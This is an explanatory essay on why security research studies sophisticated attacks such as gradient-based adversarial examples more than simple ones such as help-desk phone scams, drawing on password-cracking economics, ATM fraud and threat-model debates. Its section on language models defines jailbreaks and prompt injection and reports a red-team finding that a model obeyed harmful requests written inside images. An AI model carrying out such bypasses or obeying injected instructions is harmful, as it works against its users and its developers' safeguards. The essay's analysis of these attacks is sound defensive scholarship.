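# Why security research overlooks simple attacks in favour of sophisticated ones

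## What makes an attack simple, and what a threat model leaves out

Much published computer security research concerns technically demanding attacks, such as inputs optimised numerically against a machine-learning model (a program that learns its behaviour from data). Many intruders, however, get in with stolen passwords, telephone calls or, against chatbots, instructions typed by hand. Some researchers regard this mismatch as wasted effort, while others think research should study the strongest attack. They disagree partly about facts and partly about words, since "simple" and "overlooked" can each mean several things.

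### Two ways into one account

Suppose an intruder wants access to an employee's account at a large company. One way is to start by copying the company's password database. A well-run server stores only hashes of the passwords, which are the outputs of a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The intruder can then guess a password, run it through the same function and compare the result with the stored hash.

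An attacker guessing passwords offline is not locked out after several wrong guesses, so the only limit is the cost of computation. Blocki, Harsha and Zhou (2020), in *On the Economics of Offline Password Cracking*, modelled an attacker who tries the most common passwords first and stops when the next guess would cost more than its expected return. If a cracked password sells for $4, a guess with a one-in-a-million chance of success is worth four millionths of a dollar, so the attacker makes it only if computing the hash costs less than that. They estimated that such an attacker would crack at least 51% of the passwords in a breach at Yahoo. Hash functions that also require a lot of memory make each guess more expensive, and could reduce that share to below 22.2% without making users wait a full second to log in.

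The other route is the telephone. FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023, updated July 2025), the US agencies' advisory on a criminal group, describes callers who pose as employees and persuade help-desk staff to reset a password and move the second login check, such as a phone prompt, to a device the callers control. In a lawsuit against Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, the US cleaning-products maker Clorox alleges that an intruder got into its network in 2023 in much this way. The intruder "just called the Cognizant Service Desk" and asked for credentials, according to the complaint as reported by SecurityWeek. By The Record's account of the complaint, the help-desk worker asked the caller to connect to the company's private network first, but the caller had no password for that either, and the worker reset both. Cognizant disputes the blame. It replied that Clorox had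 hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services and had an "inept" security system of its own, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*.

Attackers also phone staff while posing as the IT department. *IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access* (Markovic, 2026) describes callers who use this method to take over staff members' Microsoft 365 sessions and steal data for extortion.

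### Four meanings of "simple"

Most people would say the telephone call is the simple one of the two attacks. They might mean that it takes little effort to carry out, took little effort to discover, needs little access, or contains nothing new to a specialist.

The two attacks differ most in the access they require. An intruder can start cracking passwords only after obtaining the database, which usually takes a separate break-in, whereas the caller needs a telephone number. They differ little in discovery and originality, because guessing a password and lying about one's name are both old ideas. The effort of carrying them out is harder to compare than it looks. The FBI and CISA describe a series of calls in which the callers first learn what steps the help desk requires for a reset, then collect the details that a particular employee would have to give. The callers also use social media,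 commercial intelligence tools and leaked databases. Cracked Yahoo passwords, on the other hand, sold for between $0.70 and $1.20 in one analysis that Blocki and colleagues cite. Anyone who cracks them at a profit therefore spends about a dollar or less per account, which would pay for very little of the callers' preparation.

The effort needed to discover an attack and the effort needed to repeat it can differ far more than this, and the people who certify smartcards score them separately. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), draft guidance from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, divides an attack into "identification", the work of creating it and demonstrating it once, and "exploitation", the work of repeating it on another card. The guidance assumes that a different person repeats the attack, following a written script. In each phase,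 evaluators award points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and access to the device that the attack requires. More than a month of work counts as a bigger obstacle in exploitation, where it earns 8 points, than in identification, where it earns 5.

The extreme case is a card whose maker has put the same secret master key in every copy. Reading that key out of the chip may take an expert laboratory months. Repeating the attack earns no points, because the script already contains the key. ENISA has evaluators add the two scores. The sum suits a certifier who asks whether anyone will ever break the card, but it is a poor guide to how many people could break it the week after somebody publishes the key. According to the guidance, full sharing of scripts is a worst case, since rival criminal groups may keep theirs to themselves.

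A simple attack takes little expertise, money, access or computation to carry out, even if it was hard to think of. A sophisticated attack needs specialist knowledge, privileged access or heavy computation. A sophisticated attack can become simple when somebody packages it as a tool. This often happens with a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers exploit before its maker has a fix available. An expert may need months to find the flaw, but a novice may need only minutes to use the finished tool. Neither definition depends on originality, which matters to reviewers of scientific papers but which an intruder has no reason to care about.

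### Threat models

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and people judge a system's security against it. It also determines which attacks are out of scope. Eric Rescorla's book *SSL and TLS*, on the protocols that encrypt web traffic, treats excluding some attacks as essential, because designers who try to counter every possible threat get stuck. Internet standards exclude some attacks too. *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model*, from the IETF, which writes those standards, describes a 2003 guideline that assumes the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel between two computers, but that the computers themselves have not been compromised. A protocol can be secure under that model and still do little to protect a user whose laptop is running spyware.

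The password study also has a threat model, in which Blocki and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how common each password is, knows nothing personal about the user, and stops guessing when it is no longer profitable. These assumptions are sensible for a stolen database, but they exclude attacks made by phone. A company could adopt the memory-hard functions that the study recommends, defeat most cracking, and still have a help desk that resets passwords for any caller who sounds convincing. The study was about password storage, so a company would be wrong to treat its findings as a verdict on the safety of its accounts.

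In machine learning, threat models differ mainly in what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker can see inside the model, while a black-box attacker can usually only send inputs and read the answers. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls black-box attacks the most practical kind and says the main reason for white-box analysis is to test a system against the worst case. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it must beat. An attacker who knows every parameter of a model can still design a non-adaptive attack by ignoring a filter that the developer has placed in front of the model.

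### The standard problem for adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use the term in this broad sense. NIST's glossary has a narrower one, a "modified testing sample", which fits the bulk of the research but not the spammer who composes an image from scratch to slip past a filter. The usual object of study is a perturbation, a change made to an existing input, which researchers normally keep below a set size. Gilmer and colleagues found the same rules in well over fifty papers on defences. The attacker receives an input x whose correct label is y, and looks for the change δ that solves this problem:

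maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct one. The size of the change is ‖δ‖, and the largest size allowed is ε. One common measure of size is the largest change to any single number in the input, so ε = 0.1 lets the attacker raise or lower every number by up to 0.1.

A linear classifier, for example, multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds the results, and decides by whether the total is above or below zero. With weights (3, −2, 1) and input (0.2, 0.1, 0.1), the score is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. If this positive answer is correct, the loss rises as the score falls, so the attacker lowers every number with a positive weight and raises every number with a negative one. With ε = 0.1, the best change is δ = (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1). The input becomes (0.1, 0.2, 0), the score becomes 0.3 − 0.4 + 0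 = −0.1, and the decision flips.

The score fell by 0.6, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1). There are eight ways to move all three numbers by exactly 0.1, and only this one changes the decision, so picking one at random would succeed one time in eight. The gap between well-chosen and random changes is wider in a model with thousands of inputs, because well-chosen changes all push the score the same way while random ones mostly cancel out.

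A gradient-based attack calculates how each part of an input affects the model's error and changes the input accordingly. For the linear classifier, this only requires reading the signs of the weights, and a single step gives the exact answer. In a neural network, the effect of each number depends on all the others, so the attacker typically takes many small steps and gets an approximate answer. A defence may therefore survive only because the search missed a change that would have worked.

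The calculation usually requires white-box access. But if the linear classifier reports its score, an outsider can recover all three weights with four queries, one on the original input and three that each change one number slightly. The same method takes 150,001 queries on an image with 150,000 numbers, and against a neural network it yields only an estimate that holds near that one image. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account by Microsoft's AI red team, notes that gradient-based methods take a lot of computation and that most commercial AI systems do not offer the full access these methods typically need.

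The cap on ‖δ‖ leaves out more than any other part of this threat model. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture or put a border round it. A thief with a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition can show it anything. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make changes no human could notice, and found no compelling example. ‖δ‖ is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it makes ‖δ‖ large.

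### Attacks on language models

A language model is a machine-learning model that produces text in reply to text. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads to turn it against its user's wishes. For example, a scammer might hide instructions in an email that an assistant will summarise. NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection and uses "prompt injection" for attacks by the user as well. An attacker can write a jailbreak or a prompt injection by hand or compute it with gradients, so neither term indicates whether an attack is simple.

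Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack works. If a tester tries 100 forbidden requests ten times each, and 100 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 60 of the requests, the rate is 10% by attempts and 60% by targets. The rate by attempts measures how often a single try succeeds, while the rate by targets is closer to what a patient attacker would experience.

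### Three meanings of "overlooked"

An attack may be overlooked because researchers have not studied it, because they have studied it without publishing, or because the people responsible for a product have not tested for it. The work of red teams, which are people or programs authorised to act as attackers and find a system's weaknesses, shows why these cases differ. By October 2024 Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, but the paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues presents only five case studies. Attacks that a company tests for every month can therefore be nearly absent from the literature. Dozens of papers can also examine a perturbation that nobody has tried on a given product.

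In one of the five cases, the team tested a model that accepts both images and text. It usually refused harmful requests sent as text, but often complied when similar requests were written inside an image. A tester who used only text would have passed the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that testing the generative model alone will probably miss faults in the input filters, databases and other components around it. Counting published papers cannot detect such omissions, because it can show that an attack is rare in print but not what companies do in private.

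### How an attacker chooses

How attackers choose among their options is a separate question from what researchers study. The usual starting point is a rule from economics: an attacker chooses the path with the largest value of p × G − c, where p is the chance of success, G the gain and c the cost, and doesn't attack if no path has a value above zero.

Invented figures for the two routes into the employee's account illustrate the rule. Suppose the account is worth $100,000. A telephone campaign costs $500 and works one time in five, for an expected profit of $19,500. Stealing and cracking the database costs $50,000 and works three times in five, for an expected profit of $10,000. The attacker therefore chooses the telephone campaign, even though cracking succeeds three times as often. If the help desk starts checking identities and the caller's chance of success drops to one in twenty, the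 campaign's expected profit falls to $4,500 and cracking becomes the better choice. Cracking also becomes the better choice if the help desk changes nothing but the cost of cracking falls below $40,500.

The rule leaves out punishment. In *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, Buldas, Laud and colleagues also subtract the attacker's expected penalty, with one figure for attacks that succeed and another for attacks that fail. In their worked example, an attack costs $14,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of bringing in $150,000, so the rule gives an expected profit of $1,000. Expected penalties of $2,000 after a success and $1,000 after a failure turn that into an expected loss of $100, so the attacker decides not to attack.

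Both versions assume that the attacker cares about the average result but not the spread around it, can put a money value on every goal, and knows the available paths well enough to estimate p and c. Buldas and colleagues argue that even fear or reputation among hackers can be given a money value, but they say that terrorism fits poorly. The assumption about knowledge is also doubtful. An attacker who has never heard of a method cannot choose it, however profitable it would be, and one who has just watched a rival succeed by telephone may not look for other methods.

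## The case that research effort goes to the wrong attacks

The complaint that researchers study the wrong attacks is older than machine-learning security. Ross Anderson made it about cash machines in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993). Anderson, then a research student at Cambridge, was an expert witness for customers suing their banks over withdrawals they denied making. By his later account in *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (2015), 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million. To find out how thieves took the money, he interviewed former bank employees and criminals, read victims' statements and searched the literature.

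### Cash-machine fraud

Banks at the time typically computed a customer's PIN by encrypting the account number with a secret key and taking four digits from the result. Anyone with the key could work out the PIN for every account, so equipment makers concentrated on guarding the key. They sold banks "security modules", in effect PCs in safes, so that even the bank's own programmers would never see the key unencrypted.

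Most of the thieves Anderson learned about did not try to obtain the cryptographic key. A bank clerk in Hastings issued an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200 with it. The bank did not believe the customer when she complained, and the theft was discovered only because the clerk confessed. In Winchester, two men stood in cash-machine queues, watched people type their PINs and picked up their discarded receipts. The bank had printed the full account number on these receipts, and the men copied the numbers on to blank cards. Other thieves stole cards from the post, a method that accounted for an estimated 30% of British payment-card losses. In High Wycombe, criminals set up a market stall where customers swiped their cards and entered their PINs into a terminal connected to a PC.

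Anderson also collected more technical weaknesses, such as badly chosen keys and security modules that a thief could drill open. Only two of these cases had led to losses, and he thought both could equally be called implementation mistakes. He concluded that the designers' threat model "was completely wrong" and that most research and development in computer security had marginal relevance to real needs.

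Anderson's explanation was that designers hardly ever heard about real failures. After an air crash, the airline, the insurer, the manufacturer, the pilots' union and the aviation authority all investigate, and flying instructors pass on the findings. Cryptographers had nothing similar. Governments, their largest customers, kept failures secret, and British banks told customers who complained that they were mistaken or lying. Most thefts by staff appeared as withdrawals from machines near the victim's home or workplace, which the banks took as a sign that the customer had been careless. Banks did not learn from each other's failures either. The receipt trick had cost a New York bank more than $80,000 several years before the Winchester case, yet the English bank that suffered most from it went on printing full account numbers until mid-1992, after Anderson had repeated the fraud on television.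 Companies had found their first cryptographers in the government sector, and these designers kept the assumptions they had learned there, expecting criminals to have the skills of a signals intelligence agency.

Anderson's figures suggest that thieves rarely attacked bank encryption even where it was weak, so the effort spent on making it strong does not fully explain why they left it alone. At least 1,000 American banks processed their own transactions, but only 300 of their processing centres had installed security modules by late 1990. Where a bank did the encryption in ordinary software instead, its system programmers could easily find the key. Hundreds of banks were probably open to this attack, but Anderson knew of few thefts that used it. However, he could count only frauds that somebody had noticed and explained. A programmer who computed PINs would have left no trace except withdrawals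 that the bank blamed on the customer. The figures also do not show that banks could have done without encryption, which nearly all of them used in some form.

Anderson did not expect the pattern to last. Researchers at a Canadian bank had calculated that finding a key that protected PINs sent between banks, by trying every possibility, would take about £30,000 of specialist computer time, which he thought organised crime could easily afford. He also described a large British bank that had written the encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without tying it to the account number. Criminals took fifteen years to work out how to exploit this, after which a written account of the method appears to have circulated in British prisons. A researcher who had found the flaw in its first year would have helped the bank, even though nobody was using the attack yet.

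### The argument in general form

Later researchers in machine learning have generalised Anderson's complaint. A defence is useful to the extent that it makes real attackers' work harder, and attackers take the easiest route to what they want. The attacks that researchers study most are not the easiest, so work on them adds little security.

The case starts from a premise that few people in security would dispute. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Hyrum Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that an attacker with enough resources can break any system, so a defence can only make an attack take more time and equipment or make failure worse for the attacker. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) take the same idea from a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, who called it the "work factor".

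In the invented example, an attacker trying to get into an employee's account expects to make $19,500 by telephoning and $10,000 by cracking the password. Suppose the company pays for a new hash function that adds $30,000 to the cost of cracking. Cracking would now lose the attacker $20,000 on average, but the attacker was already going to telephone and still expects to make $19,500, so the new defence has not reduced the attacker's expected profit.

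The result changes if the company has already trained its help desk, because cracking is then the attacker's better choice. The new hash function now cuts the value of the attacker's best option from $10,000 to $4,500. A defence against the second-best attack is worth nothing until somebody blocks the best one, and may then be worth a lot. Research can take years to reach products, so the cheapest attack when a project starts may no longer be the one that matters when it ends.

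The claim that attackers take the cheapest sufficient route is also less reliable when the target is valuable. In the original figures, cracking works 60% of the time and telephoning 20%, so cracking becomes more profitable once the account is worth more than $123,750. But a caller can try again. If the attempts were independent, five telephone campaigns would cost $2,500 in total and have a 67% chance of at least one success, making them both cheaper than cracking and more likely to work. A rich attacker therefore has most reason to pay for a sophisticated attack when the simple one is unavailable, or when one failed attempt would alert the victim.

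### What an attacker may change

Gilmer and colleagues apply the argument to adversarial examples. They first distinguish five cases by how much freedom an attacker has over the input.

| Kind of input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes no human can detect | No convincing one found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any change that keeps its content | Illegal stream of a boxing match |
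| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a human | Banned visitor in disguise, with guards watching |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam, or malware that must still run |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition |

The standard rules in defence papers, which cap the size of the change, are closest to the top row. Most attackers known to exist belong in lower rows.

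This would matter less if a defence against tiny changes also helped against large ones. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, had helped to introduce the size cap as a toy problem, in the hope that its solution would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues tested whether it did, using a defence for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Nobody had managed to break that defence with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they let the attacker change the background as much as necessary while leaving the digit readable, the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle often worked too. That attack needed no access to the model's internals and found an error after a median of six queries. One defence on one collection of digits is a small sample, but it was the best defence then available for MNIST.

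An attacker can even submit ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model makes a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the "test set attack", and point out that many defences make it easier because they raise the model's error rate on ordinary inputs. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a photograph shows a hot dog, fooled it for fun with no apparent expertise in machine learning. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (Modern Descartes, 2018), a blog post reviewing Gilmer and colleagues' paper, concludes that developers should plan for crowds of internet trolls before a sophisticated adversary.

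In the paper, Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors on this point. He argues that the number of errors a model makes is often less important for security than whether an attacker can find one easily, repeat it and use it against other models. Gradient-based attacks do well by that standard because they lead an attacker directly to errors so rare that random guessing would almost never find them.

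### The stop sign

Researchers often use the example of a self-driving car to motivate work on small changes. An attacker alters a stop sign slightly, and the car misreads it and drives into the junction. One group had made such signs with stickers, although Gilmer and colleagues describe the results as far from subtle. They point out that someone who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it over. Neither method requires any knowledge of machine learning, and knocking the sign over works from every camera angle and in any light.

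This comparison leaves out how long each attack lasts. Drivers will notice a bagged sign, and somebody will take the bag off, perhaps within hours. A sign with a few stickers still looks like a stop sign to people and could mislead cars for weeks. Stealth therefore increases the attacker's gain from the same work and may reduce the risk of punishment.

Gilmer and colleagues accept that an attack which is harder to notice may last longer and be easier to deny, but they reply that this makes stealth useful to the attacker, not necessary. An attacker who cannot find an invisible change will settle for a visible one, so a defence that stops only invisible changes leaves plenty of options. They add that self-driving cars must cope with missing signs anyway, since the wind blows some down and some junctions never had one. That answer is convincing when the car fails to see a sign, but weaker when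 the car misreads it as a different instruction, such as a higher speed limit.

A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras has a better reason for stealth, because the police may stop the car and look at the number plate. Researchers have proposed making small computed changes to the plate so that cameras misread it. Gilmer and colleagues expect such a driver to use fake mud or a retractable cover instead, since these also prevent a person reviewing the photograph from reading the plate.

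### Counting the whole system and the human labour

Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to cover the whole system around a machine-learning model. They report that a spammer on Facebook has to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity before reaching the kind of content classifier that researchers usually attack. Blocked spammers usually cannot tell which check blocked them. An attack that needs thousands of answers from the classifier may be blocked before it gets them, so its success rate against the classifier alone can exaggerate the danger.

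Testing the model alone can also miss dangers. Evtimov and colleagues had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users, and found that weaknesses often came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed them. Although Evtimov co-wrote the stop-sign sticker study, he and his colleagues concluded that the adversarial examples most common in the literature are "not a significant concern for real-world deployments". They were describing systems at one organisation in 2020.

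Apruzzese and colleagues also ask designers to put costs into the threat model. A designer would estimate how likely an attack is from what it would cost and earn the attacker, simulate it to measure the damage, and then compare the resulting risk with the price of a countermeasure. Researchers usually measure an attacker's cost in queries, which omits human labour. Apruzzese and colleagues show how misleading this can be with a 2021 competition in which contestants had to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page:

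| Final rank | Queries | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two experts, finishing on day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Not published |
| 3 | 608 | One person, finishing on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Probably little, because the team automated its queries |

The winners used about half as many queries as the third-placed contestant, but their entry took up to 84 person-days, compared with 12 for the third-placed entry. The difference in actual work is probably smaller, because the winners spent part of that time waiting to see how their rivals did. Still, a criminal who pays for labour by the hour would be unlikely to choose the winning method.

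Labour also affects the cost of gradient-based attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the expensive part is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable signature, rather than the optimisation.

Apruzzese and colleagues are more cautious about what attackers do than their title suggests. In a sample of real phishing pages they found crude tricks such as blurred logos, but they could not rule out that someone had used gradients to make a few of the pages. They ended their 2023 conference talk on the paper by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)." They also say it is legitimate to study attackers with perfect knowledge. They accept each paper they criticise as sound on its own terms, but object to what the research as a whole overlooks.

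### When a robust model pays for itself

Defenders have costs too. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, calculate when a company should buy a "robust" model, one that adversarial examples cannot easily fool. Such models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose the normal model has accuracy A, the robust one has accuracy A − z, and a share q of all inputs are attacks. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the normal model, while the robust model makes errors on attacks only as often as on anything else. The two error rates are then:

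normal model: (1 − q)(1 − A) + q

robust model: 1 − A + z

If all errors are equally harmful, the two models perform equally well when z = q × A, where z is the accuracy the robust model gives up, q is the share of inputs that are attacks, and A is the normal model's accuracy. If the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. This leaves out the computation needed to train the robust model, which Raff and colleagues put at 100 to more than 1,000 times that needed for a normal model.

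The answer depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same. Even if the robust model is only 90% accurate, it is worth using when a successful attack costs more than 5.5 times as much as an ordinary error. Raff and colleagues give the example of a lender. A borrower approved by mistake may repay voluntarily or under a court order, whereas a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad, so the losses can differ by orders of magnitude. They accept that a robust model can be worthwhile in such cases.

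The calculation also treats the share of attacks as fixed. Attackers follow profit, so a share that is 1% at a company today could be much higher soon after somebody finds an attack that works reliably. An estimate based on last year's incidents is therefore least reliable when a new attack appears.

### Claims that no observation can refute

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that experience often cannot weed out defences that achieve little. A single break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure, since a break-in may still come later. Nobody can therefore refute the claim that a password must have more than six characters to be safe, because that would require showing that a shorter password is safe. Herley had used a six-character password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, and even that does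 not refute the claim. One successful attack does, however, disprove a claim that a measure is sufficient.

The weaker claim that a measure "improves security" is also hard to disprove, even by comparing people who use the measure with people who do not. If the two groups fare equally well, supporters can say that the measure is a backup that matters only when other defences fail, that attackers have found an easier route for the moment, or that the attack is too rare to show up in the data. If an attack strikes one user in a million each year, a proper test would need millions of users over several years. Any of these replies may be true, but someone who always accepts them cannot discover that a measure is useless.

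Herley concludes that security advice can only accumulate, because new attacks add measures to the list and no evidence ever removes one, or even shows which measures matter most. He cites a calculation that following the usual advice for 100 accounts, with a different strong password for each, would mean memorising 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi. He wants to require a measure's supporters to state the conditions under which it should make a visible difference. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" does not qualify, because supporters can always say that the attackers so far were not motivated enough. He accepts that very high-value targets may be unable to risk omitting any defence. He is also less worried about one-off work, such as proving a protocol correct, than about daily burdens on users.

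Herley's main example is passwords, but the argument fits adversarial examples closely. Years without an incident cannot refute the claim that a model is insecure if small perturbations can fool it, because that claim is about what security requires. A counterexample can refute the claim that a particular defence is sufficient to stop every change smaller than ε, and by 2018 three papers had shown that 18 such defences were weaker than their designers had reported. Researchers can therefore correct one another about whether a defence works without ever learning whether anybody needed it. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends that security claims evolve through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories should, but this process cannot identify unnecessary defences.

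The objection that today's expensive attack may become cheap has the same problem, because without further detail it would justify any amount of work on any attack. Gilmer and colleagues accept that researchers should consider hypothetical threats, but want them to favour situations drawn from real systems. They suggest that work on small perturbations with no such connection could be presented as basic research into how models learn. Goodfellow adds that such research may later prove useful for security. Anderson's warning about the key search is a good model for anyone who wants to make the stronger claim that an attack is a security threat, since he named the key, put the price at £30,000, and said who could afford it.

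## The case for studying the strongest possible attack

Researchers who study sophisticated attacks can accept nearly all of Anderson's findings about cash machines and still defend their work. Thieves may prefer easy methods, but a defence has to stop whichever method they choose, including ones nobody has used yet.

### A claim about every attacker

A system is secure if no attacker, within some stated limits, can defeat it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues call this a "negative goal" in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender must show that none does. In cryptography, a formal security property typically covers every possible attacker who meets certain assumptions, such as a limit on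 computing power, according to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

Ordinary testing is bad at finding rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, and an even chance requires about 693 million tests. An attacker looks for the failure deliberately. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend worst-case tests even to people who worry only about accidents, since a system that survives a powerful attacker will probably survive bad luck too.

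Weak attacks also err in only one direction, by making a model look more robust than it is. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 photographs correctly, but 900 of them could each be changed slightly to fool it. Its true robustness is 10%. A strong attack that finds 850 of those changes gives an estimate of 15%, and a weak one that finds 50 gives an estimate of 95%. No attack can make the model look worse than it is, because every change it finds is a real failure. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) states formally that measured robustness is an upper bound on true robustness, and that stronger attacks tighten this bound.

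This argument conflicts with the economic view of security about how to treat cost. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers a lot of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, and they leave for later the question of how much it costs to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can overcome in a day does not offer the kind of security that encryption does. Apruzzese and colleagues would ask how much the cluster costs to rent. If the rent is $5,000, the defence is nearly useless for a bank's payment system but may be quite good for keeping advertisements off a hobby forum.

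### Kerckhoffs's principle

Testers must also decide what the attacker knows. The usual answer comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. His second rule was that a system must remain secure even if the enemy steals it, so only the key has to stay secret. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers assume that the enemy already has the design, though they don't have to publish it. This is sensible because an army can change a key much more quickly than it can replace all its equipment.

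Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning by assuming that the attacker knows exactly how a defence works. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot deduce it by querying the system. The secret can be a new random number for each input, but not a fixed one added to every output, because an attacker who knows what the output should have been can find the number by subtraction.

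Researchers demand adaptive attacks because, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that blocks it, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Surviving earlier attacks is therefore only a preliminary check. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) likewise holds that a test with a fixed attack is relevant only to the extent that the attack would find adversarial examples if they existed.

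Kerckhoffs's principle covers what attackers know, but not what they want or what they are free to change. A study can follow the principle by giving the attacker every parameter of a model, yet allow only invisible changes to a photograph. Gilmer and colleagues' objection that no known attacker works under that restriction would still apply to the study.

### From harder attacks to easier ones

Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist known for breaking published defences, answers that objection in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"* (2022), which looks back on an influential paper about small perturbations that he wrote with his doctoral adviser. He agrees that real attackers may make very large changes or invent a new input. But he writes that researchers restrict themselves to small changes because these are harder, and anyone who can do the harder task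 can also do the easier one.

The reasoning is sound for attacks. Every change of size 0.1 or less is also a change of size 0.3 or less, so an attack that works within the tighter limit is available within the looser one. In symbols:

max L(x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ 0.1 is at most max L(x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ 0.3

A defence has to keep the loss low, but a low value on the left does not mean that the value on the right is also low. The earlier linear classifier has a score of 0.5, which falls by 6ε under the worst change of size ε. At ε = 0.08 the score falls to 0.02, which is still positive, so the classifier provably withstands every change of that size. At ε = 0.1 the score falls to −0.1 and the classifier fails.

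Gilmer and colleagues' test on MNIST showed that larger models can fail in the same way. The defence they tested used adversarial training, in which a model trains on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), this protection still does not transfer from one threat model to another. Carlini and colleagues accept that limit in their 2019 guide. They call the small-change threat model "highly limited", but argue that a model which fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

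That last step requires the realistic attacker to be able to do everything the laboratory attacker did. Often the realistic attacker can change more but knows less. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of the camera, but cannot read the face-recognition model's parameters or set individual pixels. Knowledge and freedom have to be considered separately:

| Result when the attacker knows everything and may make only small changes | This also holds for | This may not hold for |
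|---|---|---|
| An attack succeeds | Attackers who know everything and may make larger changes | Attackers who cannot see inside the model |
| A defence stops every attack | Attackers who know less and may make only small changes | Attackers who may make larger changes |

Carlini's argument also does not show that the harder attack was worth the effort. Drawing random lines across the digits was enough to prove that the MNIST model could fail. The harder attack is worth the work when the easy ones have failed, or when the size limit itself matters.

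### Work for engineers and work for researchers

When a help desk resets passwords for strangers, the problem and its remedy, checking who is calling, are both already known. Many researchers would leave the fix to the company. Dave Aitel, a security specialist, made a similar complaint about "junk hacking", the testing of devices such as blenders and bed-warmers for flaws. He thought it a huge waste of time, according to the blog post *The Hierarchy of Information Security Talks*. The post partly agrees with him but adds that most talks at most security conferences are just as repetitive.

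*Security Research Lacks Scientific Significance* (2024), another blog post, extends the complaint to most of the field. Somebody finds a flaw, the vendor issues an update, and the finding no longer matters. Since the field learns little from most flaws, the post asks whether the work should be called engineering. This reasoning favours findings that apply to many systems, rather than sophisticated attacks as such, because a flaw that took an expert six months to find becomes just as irrelevant once the vendor has fixed it. According to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), academics who attack machine-learning defences already work by that standard. They usually do not count breaking one defence as a research contribution, so published attack papers tend to look for weaknesses that eight, ten or thirteen defences share.

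Researchers can also work on attacks that have not happened yet, which a company busy with this week's incidents is unlikely to do. Simha Sethumadhavan, who studies hardware security at Columbia University, makes this case on the blog *Computer Architecture Today*. Building a prototype defence in silicon takes years, so a designer who waits for the first attack will have a defence years too late. He wants conferences to accept papers based on the question "what if X is compromised", provided the compromise is realistic. He concedes that the resulting defences may cost more than they need to, or may protect parts of a system that attackers cannot exploit in practice.

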